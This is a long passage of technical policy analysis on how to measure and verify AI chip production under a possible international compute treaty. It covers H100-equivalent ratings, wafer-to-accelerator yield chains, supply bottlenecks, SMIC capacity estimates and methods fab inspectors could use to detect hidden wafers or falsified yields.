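Numbers with fewer bits take less circuitry to multiply, so a chip can process more of them each second. Multiplying the rate by the bit length cancels this gain if the rate doubles each time the length halves, as it does here. On some newer chips the rate more than doubles, so the adjusted figure is still higher at shorter lengths.

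### Two definitions of an H100-equivalent

Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent (H100e) as 990 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or a TPP of 15,840. Readers could confuse this TPP with the draft's threshold of 16 H100s, which is also 15,840 but in TFLOP/s. Epoch AI describes its measure as a ratio of TPPs, but in practice it divides each chip's 8-bit rate by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has no native 8-bit floating-point format, it divides the 16-bit rate by 989 TFLOP/s.

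The definitions agree for the H100 but can differ for newer chips. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 TFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and, by Nvidia's specifications, about 4,500 with 8-bit and 2,250 with 16-bit numbers. Its rate triples from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, so its TPP rises from 36,000 to 54,000.

| Method | H100e per B300 | H100e for 1 million B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rate (first half of the draft's definition) | 2.3 | 2.3 million |
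| 8-bit rate (Epoch AI) | 2.3 | 2.3 million |
| TPP at 4 bits (allowed by the second half of the draft's definition) | 3.4 | 3.4 million |
| 4-bit rate divided by the H100's 8-bit rate, with no adjustment for bit length | 6.8 | 6.8 million |

The two halves of the draft's definition therefore give figures that differ by 50% for the same million chips. US export law resolves this by using the format that gives the highest TPP. An agreement could copy that rule, but it would then count 4-bit arithmetic in full, which is useful for running models but harder to use for training them.

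The choice of number format also changes the comparison between countries. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 2,000 at 4 bits, so its TPP is 8,000 in both formats, or about half an H100. One B300 equals 4.5 Ascend 950s at 8 bits and 6.75 at 4 bits. If the agreement set equal caps for both countries, Chinese negotiators would have reason to prefer 4-bit ratings, since each American chip would then use up more of the American allowance.

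The draft treaty also weights training operations and hardware by different rules. It counts training operations either as 16-bit equivalents or as the raw number in the format used, whichever is higher. Four B300s count as fewer than 14 H100e under either half of the hardware definition, so an owner could keep them unmonitored. They would perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven months, instead of two years, if they ran 4-bit arithmetic at peak rate. Few developers could train a whole model that way today, but the parties would probably want to use the same rule for both.

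### One die, several ratings

Nvidia's chips can also skip some multiplications by zero if a developer arranges the model's weights in a suitable pattern. This feature, called sparsity, doubles the H100's advertised peak. Depending on the format and whether it counted sparsity, a state that had made a million H100s could truthfully declare 989 exaFLOP/s (16-bit, without sparsity) or 3,958 exaFLOP/s (8-bit, with sparsity). An exaFLOP/s is a million TFLOP/s. Scher and colleagues, Epoch AI and the US rules all count "dense" operations, without sparsity, which is the sensible choice because many models do not have the required pattern.

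A chip's peak rate also depends on how many of its processor blocks are switched on and how fast its clock runs:

peak rate = working blocks × operations per block per clock cycle × clock speed

Each block in an H100 performs 4,096 dense 16-bit operations per cycle, so 132 blocks running at 1.83 GHz give 989 TFLOP/s. The cheaper 114-block version also runs at a lower clock speed, and the H20, made for China, is much slower still.

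| Product | Blocks in use | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full die at the top version's clock speed (not sold) | 144 | 1,079 | 1.09 |
| H100, top version | 132 | 989 | 1.00 |
| H100, cheaper version | 114 | 756 | 0.76 |
| H20 | 78 | 148 | 0.15 |

A little over half of the cheaper H100's shortfall comes from its missing blocks, and the rest from its slower clock. Nvidia lowered the H20's rate far more than its number of blocks would require. The unsold H20s mentioned earlier would count as 600,000 to 700,000 packages, but only 90,000 to 105,000 H100e.

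Someone may be able to undo such a reduction after the declaration. A manufacturer can disable blocks permanently by burning out tiny fuses on the die, or it can restrict performance with software that someone might later replace. A power limit also reduces performance, because a chip that reaches it slows its clock. The cheaper H100 draws at most 350 watts, compared with 700 for the top version. If states could rate chips at the power limit they shipped with, a state could set the limit low, declare a small total, and let the operator raise the limit later. An agreement should therefore rate each model at the highest speed its hardware can reach, and count a block as disabled only if nobody can turn it back on.

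The total also depends on which products count as AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At that ratio, 10 million gaming PCs would add 1 million to 3.3 million H100e to a national total. The US rules exclude chips that have a TPP below 4,800 (about 0.3 of an H100) and are not designed or marketed for data centres. A treaty would need a similar cut-off, and designers might then make chips that fall just below it.

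### What chip counts miss

Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 show why a state might accept these complications.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9× |
| H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26× |
| H100e per accelerator | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6× |

These figures include Huawei chips that use stockpiled or smuggled memory and Huawei chips without HBM. Nvidia's lead is therefore much smaller than its nearly 200-fold lead over output from Chinese-made HBM alone. Counting accelerators would still hide most of Nvidia's lead. If both countries accepted a cap of 1.5 million accelerators a year and kept their 2026 mix of models, the United States would add about 5.9 million H100e and China 0.9 million.

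A cap in H100e would let each country choose between many weak chips and fewer strong ones. Designers could not get around the cap by building larger packages, because each package would count by its computing power.

The Huawei total depends on Epoch AI's exception for the 910C. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s account for about 540,000 H100e, which leaves 340,000 for the 430,000 910Cs, or 0.79 each. If the 910C had to process 8-bit numbers at its 16-bit speed, a strict 8-bit comparison would halve its rating and reduce Huawei's total from about 880,000 to about 710,000. This difference is too small to affect the comparison with Nvidia, because Epoch AI says Huawei's output would reach only 6% of Nvidia's even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. But a state close to its cap could free about a fifth of that cap by getting the other parties to agree to the lower rating.

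### Peak rate and useful performance

Few AI systems come close to a chip's peak rate, and the gap differs between chips. Epoch AI describes H100e as an on-paper comparison that leaves out memory, networking, software and the type of work.

Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same compute dies and therefore the same FLOP/s rating, but the 950DT can move two and a half times as much data per second to and from memory. For work that depends on memory, Epoch AI also counts chips by dividing each one's memory bandwidth by the H100's. It projects that Huawei's output from Chinese-made HBM in 2028 will be just under 1 million H100e by arithmetic speed and 2.8 million by memory bandwidth.

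Large models also run on many chips at once, and these chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each of the 72 accelerators can send 900 GB per second to the others, but only 100 GB per second to chips outside the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips at about 400 GB per second each. A million chips have the same aggregate FLOP/s whether they are installed in such systems or in separate computers.

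Software can have an even larger effect. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per accelerator with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. It also reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

A chip's actual performance depends on software and memory as well as its peak FLOP/s. This is a serious objection to using FLOP/s to predict what a country's AI companies can do, but it matters less for a production limit. Software can improve long after a chip leaves the factory, and a rating based on measured performance would then rise even if nobody had made another chip. The peak rate is a ceiling that better software cannot raise. The manufacturer fixes the memory when it packages the chip, so a declaration could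 list each model's memory capacity and bandwidth next to its peak rate.

### Quantity limits in export law

Governments have already written limits on quantities of AI chips in units of computing performance. The largest scheme was the AI diffusion rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. It left close US partners mostly unrestricted and kept the existing strict controls on China. For most other countries, it set limits on the total TPP of the chips covered. The last column gives these limits as the equivalent number of H100s, based on the H100's TPP.

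| Limit in the diffusion rule | TPP | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments to one buyer in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Chips installed in one country under ordinary licences, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Chips an approved company could have in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A country could have used up its 790 million TPP with 49,900 H100s or, at the highest rating, 14,600 B300s. The country and company limits applied to the installed stock, so chips that broke or left the country no longer counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a planned public dashboard that would list the TPP allocated to each country and the TPP licensed so far.

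The scheme shows that officials could write a quota in TPP. However, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the scheme offers little evidence of how such a quota works in practice. In a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, applicants were still asked to state the total TPP of the AI chips they wanted to export.

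The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), which covers sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, uses two units of measurement. Its introduction limits shipments to China and Macau to 50% of the "total product shipped" to US customers. The regulation itself applies that limit to aggregate TPP, but in another paragraph the Bureau asks the exporter how many units it has shipped in the United States.

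For a single chip model, a limit based on chip count and one based on total TPP give the same answer. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China, and the TPP of those chips would also be half of the US total. The two limits would differ only if the model's performance changed over time. To guard against this, the rule calls for the chip's TPP, its memory and interconnect specifications, its peak power consumption at maximum TPP, and an explanation of any changes since launch. An independent laboratory must also test samples before export.

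Both rules apply to chips whose designers have published a specification, and neither limits what a factory makes. They show that TPP can serve as an accounting unit once someone has counted the chips and identified their models.

### The centrifuge comparison

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed a similar problem by limiting the number and type of centrifuges rather than their total capacity. For ten years, it limited enrichment at the Natanz plant to 5,060 centrifuges of Iran's oldest type, the IR-1, and allowed newer types only for restricted research. The negotiators could have capped Iran's capacity in separative work units (SWU) per year, since the SWU measures the effort of separating uranium isotopes.

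Inspectors can count centrifuges and recognise their type. To use a figure in SWU, they would have had to agree on how well each machine performed, which depends on its speed, its condition and how the operator connects it to the others. An IR-1 produces roughly one SWU a year and some newer types produce several times as much, so the deal's limit on the number of centrifuges limited capacity only because the deal also fixed their type.

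Like a centrifuge, an accelerator is a machine whose output depends on its design. States could likewise agree on a list of permitted models and cap the number of each. Negotiators would use FLOP/s only once, to decide how many of one model to allow in exchange for another, and inspectors would count accelerators.

The comparison is limited because Iran had one permitted centrifuge type for production enrichment, while chip designers bring out new models almost every year. A fixed list would either halt work on new models, as Scher and colleagues intend, or require an agreed rating, which TPP could provide, for each new model before production began.

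### Why a fab has no FLOP/s of its own

The diffusion rule and the H200 rule could use TPP because each chip they covered had a known design. A fab's capacity has no FLOP/s figure until someone assumes what the fab will make. Suppose a fab completes 10,000 wafers a month and gets 42 usable H100 dies from each, as in the earlier fault-tolerant example. If every die becomes a top-version H100, the fab's output is 420,000 H100e a month. If the same dies go into a product with the H20's rating, the output is 63,000 H100e a month. If the fab makes phone processors instead, its output of AI computing power is zero.

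The operator of a contract fab may not know the figure even for chips it is making, because the customer designs the chip and decides its clock speed and which blocks to switch on. US export law allows for this by presuming that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip when a fab or packaging company wants to export it. The company can rebut the presumption with a statement of the chip's TPP from an approved or authorised designer.

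Otherwise the law uses the chip's transistor count, which a manufacturer can work out for itself. The fab can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into each square millimetre. This gives an upper bound, because real designs rarely fill a die that densely, so the rule also lets companies estimate the count from the design file. The presumption no longer applies if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and is packaged either by the fab outside China and certain other countries or by an approved company. From 2029, the limit rises to 40 billion for chips without HBM. A transistor count sets a rough limit on what a chip could do, but it doesn't measure the chip's speed.

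One possible remedy is to assume the same design for every fab. The agreement would choose a reference chip, and each state would calculate

reference capacity = wafers per month × reference good dies per wafer × reference rate

With the H100 as the reference, the example fab would declare 420,000 H100e a month whatever it was making. This would stop states from choosing a weak design to make their capacity look small.

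The B300 is a fair test of the reference because TSMC makes both it and the H100 on versions of its 5 nm process family. The B300 has about 2.1 times the H100's logic area, which accounts for most of its advantage at 8 bits. From the same area of working silicon, the fab would get about 8% more computing power at 8 bits than the reference predicts, or roughly 455,000 H100e. At 4 bits it would get 62% more, or 680,000. The reference therefore remains fairly accurate between these two generations as long as the number format stays the same.

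The reference is less accurate when the process changes. The Ascend 950 has about as much logic area as the H100 but half its 8-bit performance. If the example fab belonged to SMIC and had the same area of working silicon, it would make about 215,000 H100e of Ascend 950s, but its output calculated from the reference would still be 420,000 H100e. SMIC could not simply make H100s instead, because engineers design a chip's layout for a specific process, and SMIC's transistors take up more room.

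A fixed reference would also become outdated. If the performance of AI chips continues to double every 28 months, a new chip will be about 4.4 times as fast as the reference after five years. Part of that gain will come from larger packages, which use more wafers, but no declaration would include the rest. If the parties updated the reference, a fab that had changed nothing would have to report a higher capacity, and the parties would need to recalculate its earlier declarations to compare them with new ones.

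For a single process, the reference figure is the number of wafers multiplied by a constant. Inspectors who had verified the wafers would have nothing further to measure, but they would learn nothing new about the fab from the figure. Its practical use is to add up the output of fabs with different processes, which requires a separate reference for each process. States would declare wafers, and the agreement would set the conversion to H100e, including the assumed yield and number format.

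## How far apart do the units fall when applied to the same production?

The separate conversions join into one chain. A state that knows how many wafers of a given chip its fabs complete can calculate the rest:

good dies = wafers × candidate dies per wafer × die yield

packages = good dies × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

HBM stacks = packages × stacks per package

aggregate FLOP/s = packages × peak rate

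Epoch AI publishes the same relation in reverse, because it starts from chips sold and wants to know how many wafers they used:

logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

For a chip with several dies, it adjusts "dies per wafer" to match, so a wafer with 64 dies supplies 32 two-die chips.

The CoWoS formula gives results close to other analysts' estimates. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and AMD used 55,000 in 2025, while J.P. Morgan estimates 192,000 and 52,000. Their estimates for Google's chips in 2025 differ more, at 81,000 and 96,000 wafers respectively, possibly because J.P. Morgan includes other chips made through the same supplier. The similar CoWoS estimates are not evidence that the logic formula is accurate, because that formula also needs the die yield.

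### Ten thousand wafers of a one-die chip

Suppose a fab completes 10,000 wafers a month of an H100-type chip, production is steady and no wafers are scrapped. Each wafer holds 63 candidate dies, so the fab makes 630,000 a month. Epoch AI's typical ranges are 50–85% for die yield and 95–99% for the packaging yield of this type of chip. At the low end of both, the state gets 315,000 good dies and 299,000 packages. At the high end, it gets 536,000 good dies and 530,000 packages.

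Nearly all of this spread comes from the die yield. An outsider who knew the exact die yield but not the packaging yield could estimate the number of packages to within 4%. If the outsider knew only the packaging yield, their high estimate would still be 70% above their low one.

NVIDIA (2022) lists five HBM stacks for the H100, so the packages contain between 1.5 and 2.65 million stacks. A count that included a disabled sixth stack would be 20% higher. At 989 TFLOP/s each in dense 16-bit arithmetic, the packages total 296 to 524 exaFLOP/s. Nvidia's preliminary ratings at launch were slightly higher, at 1,000 TFLOP/s for the top version and 800 for the cheaper version, which it later rated at 756.

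### The same wafers in a two-die chip

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. In a breakdown of its manufacturing cost, Epoch AI puts each logic die at about 800 mm², which gives 64 candidate dies per wafer. Dies at the reticle limit of 858 mm² would give 59. Epoch AI assumes a die yield of 40–70%, most likely 60%, and a packaging yield of 65–95%.

NVIDIA's product page for an eight-chip B200 board lists a peak rate of 36 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That figure must include sparsity, because the page's 8-bit figure of 72 petaFLOP/s matches the sparse rating in a server datasheet from NVIDIA (2026). The dense rate is half that, or 18 petaFLOP/s for the board and 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip.

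| Unit, per month | H100 type, low | H100 type, high | B200 type, low | B200 type, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Good dies | 315,000 | 536,000 | 256,000 | 448,000 |
| Packaged accelerators | 299,000 | 530,000 | 83,000 | 213,000 |
| HBM stacks in them | 1.5 million | 2.65 million | 0.67 million | 1.7 million |
| Dense 16-bit exaFLOP/s | 296 | 524 | 187 | 479 |

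The high estimate for the B200 type is 2.6 times the low one. Die yield is still the larger cause (a factor of 1.75), but packaging yield also contributes a factor of 1.46. The low estimate of packaging yield is probably out of date, since TSMC fixed the main problem with this process by late 2024. With a packaging yield of 95–99%, the range narrows to 122,000–222,000 packages. The extremes are also less likely than the values in between, because they require both yields to be at their lowest or highest together.

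Uncertainty about yield makes it hard to see how the units themselves differ. The next table therefore uses the same yields for both chips, 60% for dies and 95% for packaging, and shows what a state would report if its fab switched from one chip to the other.

| Unit, per month | H100 type | B200 type | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 | none |
| Good dies | 378,000 | 384,000 | +2% |
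| Packaged accelerators | 359,000 | 182,000 | −49% |
| HBM stacks | 1.8 million | 1.46 million | −19% |
| Dense 16-bit exaFLOP/s | 355 | 410 | +16% |

Depending on the unit, the state could correctly report this as a cut of half, a cut of a fifth, no change or an increase of a sixth. The fall in packages barely depends on die size, but the increase in FLOP/s shrinks to about 7% with 858 mm² dies.

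### The scarcest component sets the output

The chain assumes that every good die finds memory and a place on a packaging line. In practice, the number of packages a country can start in a month is the smallest of three quantities:

- good dies available ÷ dies per package
- CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer
- HBM stacks available ÷ stacks per package

"Available" means new production plus imports and withdrawals from storage, minus exports and additions to storage. Multiplying the smallest quantity by the packaging yield gives the number of finished accelerators.

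Take the fab that makes 378,000 good H100-type dies a month. Suppose the country's packaging plants can process 10,000 CoWoS wafers that month, enough for 280,000 packages, but it has only 1.2 million HBM stacks, enough for 240,000 packages. The plants start 240,000 packages and finish 228,000, and the remaining 138,000 dies go into storage. A declaration in good dies would overstate the number of accelerators made that month by about two-thirds.

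The next month, imports raise the memory supply to 2.4 million stacks and packaging capacity rises to 18,000 wafers. There is now enough memory for 480,000 packages, enough packaging capacity for 504,000, and enough new and stored dies for 516,000. The plants finish 456,000 accelerators, far more than the fab's output of dies that month would allow, so an inspector who converted only that month's wafers would suspect a hidden fab.

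The scarcest component has changed in recent years. Epoch AI finds that packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest US designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS supply. TSMC then expanded that supply, and Epoch AI describes memory as the bottleneck for the rest of 2025. The four designers' share of the world's HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth.

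These shares are approximate. In many of Epoch AI's simulations for the first quarter of 2025, the designers' demand for CoWoS exceeds the total supply, which is impossible. The 97% for HBM depends on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory Epoch AI assigns to that quarter. For packaging, though, Epoch AI also cites TSMC's repeated statements that CoWoS was sold out.

A shortage can also affect one kind of packaging but not another. In mid-2025 the industry reported unused stocks building up for CoWoS-S, the older process, while CoWoS-L remained in short supply because Blackwell needed it. A national total for CoWoS would have shown spare capacity that Blackwell could not use.

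Logic was a weaker constraint throughout because AI chip designers could outbid phone and PC companies for wafers from busy advanced fabs instead of waiting for new plants. Epoch AI expects memory to stay scarce through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's 3 nm process.

These changes matter for a production cap because a cap on a plentiful component has no immediate effect. If memory limits a country to 240,000 packages a month, a cap of 350,000 good dies lets it keep making that many packages and still add to its stock of dies. The same cap starts to restrict accelerator output once memory is plentiful and the stored dies run out.

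### Why figures for the same month disagree

Even if every yield were known and there were no shortages, declarations for the same month would not match, because each plant would be working on chips due to ship at different times. Epoch AI's central estimates of the lag before shipment are 10 weeks for the completed logic wafer and 8 weeks for packaging and HBM, with ranges of 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for HBM. Processing the wafer takes even longer, at 90 to 100 days for TSMC's 7 nm processes according to Tom's Hardware.

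With those times, the logic wafer for an accelerator that ships on 31 December entered the fab in mid to late July and left in late October. The accelerator entered packaging in early November.

This would make no difference to the totals if production were steady, but AI chip production is growing. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month during 2025, which is growth of roughly 4.5% a month. The table assumes 5% monthly growth at every stage and converts each plant's December activity back into logic wafers.

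| What the plant counts in December | Equivalent logic wafers |
|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 |
| Wafers completed | 8,600 |
| Chips entering packaging | 8,400 |
| Accelerators shipped | 7,700 |

At the yields used above, 10,000 wafers should become 359,000 H100-type accelerators. The packaging plants would report about 276,000, a shortfall of 83,000 even if nobody had hidden any. When production is falling, the plants instead ship more accelerators than the month's wafer starts would yield.

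Slower fabs widen the gap. J.P. Morgan's analysts estimate that SMIC needs about six months to process an Ascend wafer and two more for packaging and assembly, according to Tom's Hardware. With an eight-month delay and the same growth, December's shipments would correspond to only about 6,800 wafers.

The delay also determines how much unfinished production exists when an agreement begins. A supply chain that has TSMC's timing and starts a steady 10,000 wafers a month has about 54,000 wafers' worth of chips in progress. If the fab started no new wafers from the first day of the agreement, its packaging plants could still finish about 1.9 million H100-type accelerators over the following months.

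Declaring quarterly totals would not remove the mismatch. Epoch AI assigns about 77% of the logic wafers and two-thirds of the HBM and packaging in a quarter's chip sales to the previous quarter. Sales can also trail production by much longer. Epoch AI assumes that 15% of the roughly 700,000 H200s Nvidia held unsold at the end of 2025 had been finished in the first quarter. Dating each declaration by a physical event, such as a wafer leaving the fab or a package passing its final test, would at least let other states compare the right months.

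### How many AI chips could SMIC make?

Published estimates for SMIC differ so widely that they look incompatible. Much of the difference comes from the unit.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues projected SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They wrote that if all of it went to dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, output would be in the "tens of millions per year". Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million accelerators for Huawei in 2026.

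The larger claim is arithmetically possible. At 60,000 wafers a month and 80 candidates per wafer, SMIC would make 57.6 million candidate dies of 665 mm² in a year. How many of them work depends on the yield, which SMIC does not publish. In Epoch AI's illustration, a 137 mm² phone chip has a 70% yield. Under a Poisson model, the same defect density gives a yield of about 18% at 665 mm². SemiAnalysis assumes a yield below 50%, according to Tom's Hardware. The table therefore uses 18% and 50%, along with Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80%.

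| One year at 60,000 wafers a month, all for the 910C | 18% die yield | 50% die yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies | 10.2 million | 28.8 million |
| HBM stacks needed | 41 million | 115 million |
| Finished 910Cs (two dies each) | 4.1 million | 11.5 million |
| H100-equivalents | 3.2 million | 9.1 million |

Patel and colleagues claim that 20,000 wafers a month could supply millions of dies. That is impossible per month, but read as an annual figure it also fits the rest of their article. They say a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity could produce over a million dies. Even 9% has room for only about 430,000 candidate dies a month, but 5.2 million a year. Tom's Hardware likewise reports the 20,000-wafer claim as several million chips annually.

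Tom's Hardware also attributes to SemiAnalysis a claim that half of SMIC's output, at a yield below 50%, would give Huawei over 5 million dies in the fourth quarter of 2026. This figure fails the same check. Half of 60,000 wafers a month is 90,000 in a quarter, which hold 7.2 million candidate dies and would give at most 3.6 million good ones. Even the 80,000 wafers a month projected for 2027 would give at most 4.8 million. A full year's production could easily reach 5 million, so this too may be an annual figure mislabeled as quarterly.

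Read as annual figures, the two forecasts describe different stages of the same supply chain. Using all of SMIC's logic capacity would require at least 41 million HBM stacks, but Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026. They thought 2 million stacks would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, but at eight stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield, the total is 200,000. They also wrote that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited, which is within the range in the table. They therefore agree with Epoch AI that memory limits production.

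Memory was already the limit in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million two-die 910Cs and almost 500,000 single-die 910Bs, but they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends of all kinds, including some with TSMC dies. A declaration in good dies would have been about 2.5 million for SMIC alone, although many of those dies had no memory to go with them.

The logic wafers in Epoch AI's estimate would take up little of SMIC's projected capacity. Allowing for the smaller dies of the Ascend 950 and the same 80% packaging yield, 1.5 million accelerators need 4,600 to 10,700 wafers a month, or 8% to 18% of the projected 60,000. The true share is somewhat different because SMIC's production time is long. Chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between about May 2025 and April 2026, when capacity was probably closer to 45,000, though some of the 910C dies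 may come from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies instead.

That stock shows how the chain works when the dies already exist. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports findings from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Government sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei, and industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2 million dies would make about 750,000 accelerators after packaging losses. Patel and colleagues put the stock at over 2.9 million dies, which would make about 1.1 million accelerators at the same packaging yield. Neither figure would appear in a Chinese declaration of wafer starts, because TSMC made the dies.

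Lower estimates of China's logic capacity would change these results. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that China makes fewer than 20,000 wafers at these levels, presumably per month, and aims for 100,000 within one to two years. Patel and colleagues gave SMIC alone more than twice as much for the end of 2025. Part of the gap may come from comparing output with capacity. But if China's true capacity were 20,000, using all of it would produce at most 9.6 million Ascend dies a year at a 50% yield, and Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators would need between 23% and 54% of the country's advanced wafers.

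J.P. Morgan's forecast is lower still. It expected Chinese fabs to supply Huawei with 800,000 to 850,000 dies in 2026, counted in units of 700 mm². The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate contain about 1.2 million such units, before any packaging losses. If J.P. Morgan is right, logic would limit Huawei's output before memory did. For its projections based on Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI assumes that memory remains the limit through 2028. It says these figures become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

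## What could inspectors check inside a fab?

Outside estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Inspectors with access to the fabs could count wafers directly and would have few sites to visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nm in 2023. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Inspectors could even stay permanently, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at every commercial nuclear power plant in the country.

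Hiding a wafer is much harder than hiding a good die, because the wafer has to go through hundreds of process steps without leaving a trace, while a manufacturer can hide a good die just by falsifying its test result.

### Records that follow each wafer

A laser marks an identity code near the edge of each wafer, and machines read it as the wafer moves through the fab. Wafers travel in sealed carriers that usually hold 25. A lot is a group of wafers that follows the same route. The manufacturing execution system, the software that schedules production, records which machines each lot visited and when, which steps it repeated, and which wafers the operators scrapped. The scanners keep their own logs of the photomasks they used and the wafers they exposed.

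A fab needs accurate records so its engineers can trace failed chips back to a faulty machine. But the operator could give inspectors an edited copy. To test for this, inspectors could pick a carrier of wafers from the factory floor and ask for its history, which would expose wafers missing from the records. They could also pick a lot from the records and ask to see it. That would expose invented wafers, which a state might add to raise the baseline for a future cut.

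The masks link each wafer to a chip design. If each mask exposes each wafer once, the wafer count for any one mask in an H100 set equals the number of H100 wafers that have reached that mask's layer. Counts for early and late layers should agree after inspectors allow for scrapped wafers, repeated exposures and the weeks between the two layers. To hide wafers, an operator would have to lower the count for every layer consistently. Inspectors could also seal a mask set once a state had used up its quota for that chip, although a fab with its own mask shop could make another set.

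Inspectors would first have to confirm that the masks belong to the declared design. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could review chip designs and test randomly selected chips against them. The review is meant to ensure that chips contain agreed control features, but it could also show which mask sets produce AI chips.

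### An upper bound from the scanners

Even if inspectors distrusted all the fab's records, they could calculate the most wafers its scanners could have processed. They would use the earlier formula for wafer starts, but assume 100% uptime, the scanners' highest speed and the fewest exposures a wafer could need. The hypothetical fab in the earlier example has 10 scanners, each of which can make 150 exposures an hour. Product A needs 18 exposures per wafer and product B needs 24.

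| What inspectors know | Exposures in a 30-day month | Most wafers, product A | Most wafers, product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and speed of scanners | 1,080,000 | 60,000 | 45,000 |
| Also that uptime was 80% | 864,000 | 48,000 | 36,000 |

Inspectors who didn't know which product the fab was making would have to assume the one that needs fewer exposures, so their upper bound would be 60,000 wafers a month. This would catch an exaggerated declaration, but it would leave room to hide 12,000 wafers a month if the true figure were 48,000.

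A counter on each scanner would narrow the gap. Suppose the counters record 864,000 exposures in a month and the operator declares 40,000 wafers of product A. Those wafers need 720,000 exposures, which leaves 144,000 unaccounted for. If one exposure in 25 is a repeat, as in the earlier example, repeats explain about 35,000 of them. The remaining exposures would be enough for about 6,100 more wafers. The operator might say that engineers used these exposures on test wafers to adjust the machines, and inspectors could ask to see those wafers.

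A counter that also read identity codes would give the number of different wafers without any assumption about exposures per wafer. If an operator marked two wafers with the same code, the counter would read that code about 36 times instead of 18.

The bound fails if the fab has a scanner that inspectors don't know about. One more machine in this fab could process up to 6,000 wafers of product A a month. Inspectors could check the number of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, the most advanced kind, against the manufacturer's delivery records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all of them. The check is weaker for SMIC, which has had to make its AI dies with older scanners. Several companies have sold those machines, and fabs use them for many kinds of chips.

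### Blank wafers, electricity and construction

Purchases of blank wafers provide a separate check on the number of starts:

opening stock + purchases = production starts + test wafers + closing stock

If a fab buys 12,500 blank wafers in a month, declares 10,000 wafer starts, and can show that 1,500 became test wafers or went into storage, 1,000 wafers are still unaccounted for. Test wafers make this count less exact because fabs use many of them and can polish and reuse them.

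Scher and Thiergart question whether the raw materials for chips are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. This is a serious objection to tracking every blank wafer worldwide, but it matters less at a known fab. The number of blank wafers a fab buys limits how many it can process, whatever chips it makes. Inspectors still could not tell from those purchases how many of the wafers carry AI chips.

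Electricity use is a rougher indicator of output. A complete shutdown, the case Barnett and colleagues had in mind, would cause a large and lasting drop. Small changes in output are harder to detect because air filters and temperature controls run at almost any level of production. If 60% of a fab's electricity use is constant, making 10% more wafers raises the total by only 4%, and a new machine or a hot month could have the same effect.

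Satellite images can reveal a new fab or an extension to an existing one. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. They expect secret fabs to become easier to build if less computing power is enough to break an agreement, since simpler fabs would then suffice. For now, undeclared output from a known fab is the more realistic risk.

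### How a false yield hides good dies

Inspectors who have verified the number of completed wafers know how many candidate dies the fab has made. They can then set up a material balance, an account in which every die must appear somewhere:

candidate dies = good dies + scrap + increase in work in progress

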